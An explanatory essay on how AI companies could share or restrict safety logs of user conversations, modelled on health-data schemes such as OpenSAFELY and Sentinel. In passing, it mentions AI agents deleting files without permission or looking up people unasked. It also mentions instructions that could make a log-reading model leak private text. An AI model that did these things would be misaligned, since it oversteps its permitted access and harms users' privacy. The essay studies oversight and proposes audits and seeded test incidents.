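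| Safe data: how much do the records reveal? | Remove what the study doesn't need and test the rest for identification | Work with coded, incomplete records |
| Safe settings: where does the work happen? | Provide a locked system from which nobody can copy text | Give up some of their usual tools |
| Safe outputs: could the results expose anyone? | Check every table and quotation before release | Wait for the check |

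In 2016, Australia's health department published medical billing records for about 2.9 million people for anyone to download, relying on coding alone to protect them. University of Melbourne researchers soon decoded the doctors' identifiers, and the department withdrew the file. The researchers later showed that they could also recognise individual patients. If the department had kept the records in a locked system, the same weak coding would have exposed them to only a few accredited researchers.

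The copyright case shows a drawback of locked systems. OpenAI let the publishers' experts inspect its training data only on laptops in a single room in San Francisco. The publishers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, refusals to install software, and the loss of their search results when engineers erased a drive. OpenAI replied in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the publishers had asked for the change that wiped the drive and could have run their searches again. Whoever is right, investigators shouldn't have to depend on the company they are investigating to keep the computers running, and a university or a regulator could host the room instead.

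#### Agreements that forbid re-identification

US health law lets a hospital share a "limited data set", which leaves out names and street addresses but may keep dates and towns. The recipient must first sign a data use agreement that specifies who may use the records and for what. The recipient also promises to report any breach and not to identify or contact the patients.

Breaking these agreements can have consequences. In 2009 a Yale team retracted a genetics paper because they had published it before the end of an embargo agreed with the National Institutes of Health, which supplied the data. But that breach was public because it appeared in a journal. Mobilewalla's alleged breach took place on its own servers, where outsiders couldn't see it, and they would also be unlikely to see a researcher paste a private conversation into a search engine.

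An AI company would therefore need a way to notice breaches. It could require outside researchers to keep logs of their AI agents' web searches, since an agent may look someone up without being asked. It could also add invented people to the records, each with a small real website, and watch for visits to those sites. The researchers would have to accept audits, and both they and their university would be liable for a breach. In return, they could use the records on their own computers, which suits long studies better than having to work in a locked room.

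#### OpenSAFELY

OpenSAFELY lets people analyse the family-doctor records of most of England's population without viewing them. Researchers at Oxford and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine built it in 2020 with two suppliers of medical software. A researcher writes code on a computer that holds only made-up patient records. The code then runs inside the suppliers' data centres, where the real records are already stored, and staff check the resulting tables before releasing them. A public website lists every run and its project, and the code is also made public.

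The team's first study, which took about six weeks, covered 17 million adults and almost 11,000 deaths from COVID-19, and found that age, deprivation and several illnesses raised the risk of death. The government had to issue a new legal direction in 2025 to widen the service beyond COVID-19 research, whereas Singapore's police needed no new legal direction before they first opened TraceTogether's records.

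An AI company that copied this would have to write realistic fake conversations, run outsiders' code on its own servers and publish a list of the runs. The list should also include searches by the company's own staff, with a delay for live investigations. It should include refused requests too, so the public could see whether the company had turned down every study of a topic such as suicide. Outside investigators would have to publish their code and work without browsing the conversations. Anthropic's programme for outside research groups already withholds raw conversations from them, though Anthropic decides which studies to run.

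Conversations are harder to handle than doctors' records, which mostly consist of standard codes for illnesses and drugs. A program for studying chats would include instructions to an AI model that reads them, and a carelessly or dishonestly written instruction could make the model copy private text into the results. The checkers would need to read the instructions as well as the tables.

#### Sentinel

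The FDA's Sentinel system, which grew out of a pilot begun in 2009, monitors drug safety without a central database of patients. Insurers and health systems keep their own records in a common format. When the FDA has a question, a coordinating centre sends each of them the same program. They run it behind their own firewalls and return summary counts.

Sentinel's pilot system was used early on to study dabigatran, a blood thinner. After the drug went on sale in 2010, doctors sent the FDA many reports of serious bleeding. The pilot showed that new users were bleeding no more often than new users of warfarin, the older drug, which suggested that doctors were simply more likely to report problems with a new medicine. This quick comparison was a useful first answer, but it made little adjustment for differences between the patients, so the FDA was right to keep looking. Its later study of older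 people on Medicare found less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran but more in the gut.

A regulator could ask several AI companies how often their agents had deleted files without permission, and get comparable counts without seeing any conversations. The companies would first have to agree on categories and on what counts as one incident. The regulator would need staff who understood each company's log and could write a program to count the incidents in it.

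Sentinel has the advantage that the insurers counting bleeding patients didn't make the drug, whereas an AI company would be counting its own failures. So the company might run the program on an incomplete log, or tell the regulator that a search was impossible. The publishers accuse OpenAI of the latter, which OpenAI denies. An inspector could test a company by adding artificial incidents to its log and checking whether it reports the right number.

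### When someone wants an exception

All of this takes time, and a reviewer who reads a threat to attack a school tomorrow can't wait for a panel. Hospitals handle this problem with "break the glass" access. A doctor who needs the record of another doctor's patient types a reason and gets in immediately, and a privacy officer reviews the entry afterwards. A provider could let two trained staff members together open one account for 24 hours, and automatically notify a reviewer outside the safety team. Even then, they should not be able to search across accounts, because an emergency about one person rarely requires searching everyone's records. Staff may come to treat ordinary cases as emergencies, so the law should require companies to publish how often they use emergency access.

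Stopping a company from changing its own rules is harder. Separation helps if an outside body holds the keys and can refuse a new use. Law also helps, though usually late. In 2004 the FTC took action against Gateway Learning, the company behind *Hooked on Phonics*, for renting out customers' data after promising not to, and for later applying a looser policy to data it already held. A company that retroactively loosens its safety-log policy risks a similar case, but it may risk nothing if it never made a clear promise. A statute would bind it regardless, as Singapore's did, although a legislature can amend a statute. Deletion doesn't depend on anyone's future good behaviour, because a new owner or advertising department can't use conversations the provider has already deleted.

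Courts can override a company's promise of confidentiality, as the order that OpenAI keep deleted chats did for a large share of ChatGPT's users. The order did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had stored nothing for them. A provider has to set up such a policy before anyone sues, since once a lawsuit begins it must keep whatever may be relevant. The publishers suing OpenAI now want it punished for continuing to delete data. A provider can ask the court to accept counts, or inspection in a locked room, instead of copies, and its request will be more convincing if it already runs such a room for researchers.

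US health researchers can hold a Certificate of Confidentiality, which forbids them to disclose identifiable information about participants in most legal proceedings without consent, even under subpoena. Congress could create similar protection for AI conversations that a provider keeps only for safety, but it would have to draft the exceptions carefully. If the protection had covered Van Rootselaar's conversations, OpenAI could have used it to withhold them from the families who are suing the company. A better statute would protect users' conversations in lawsuits between other parties, such as the publishers', but still let a court examine the records of someone whom the provider allegedly failed to stop.
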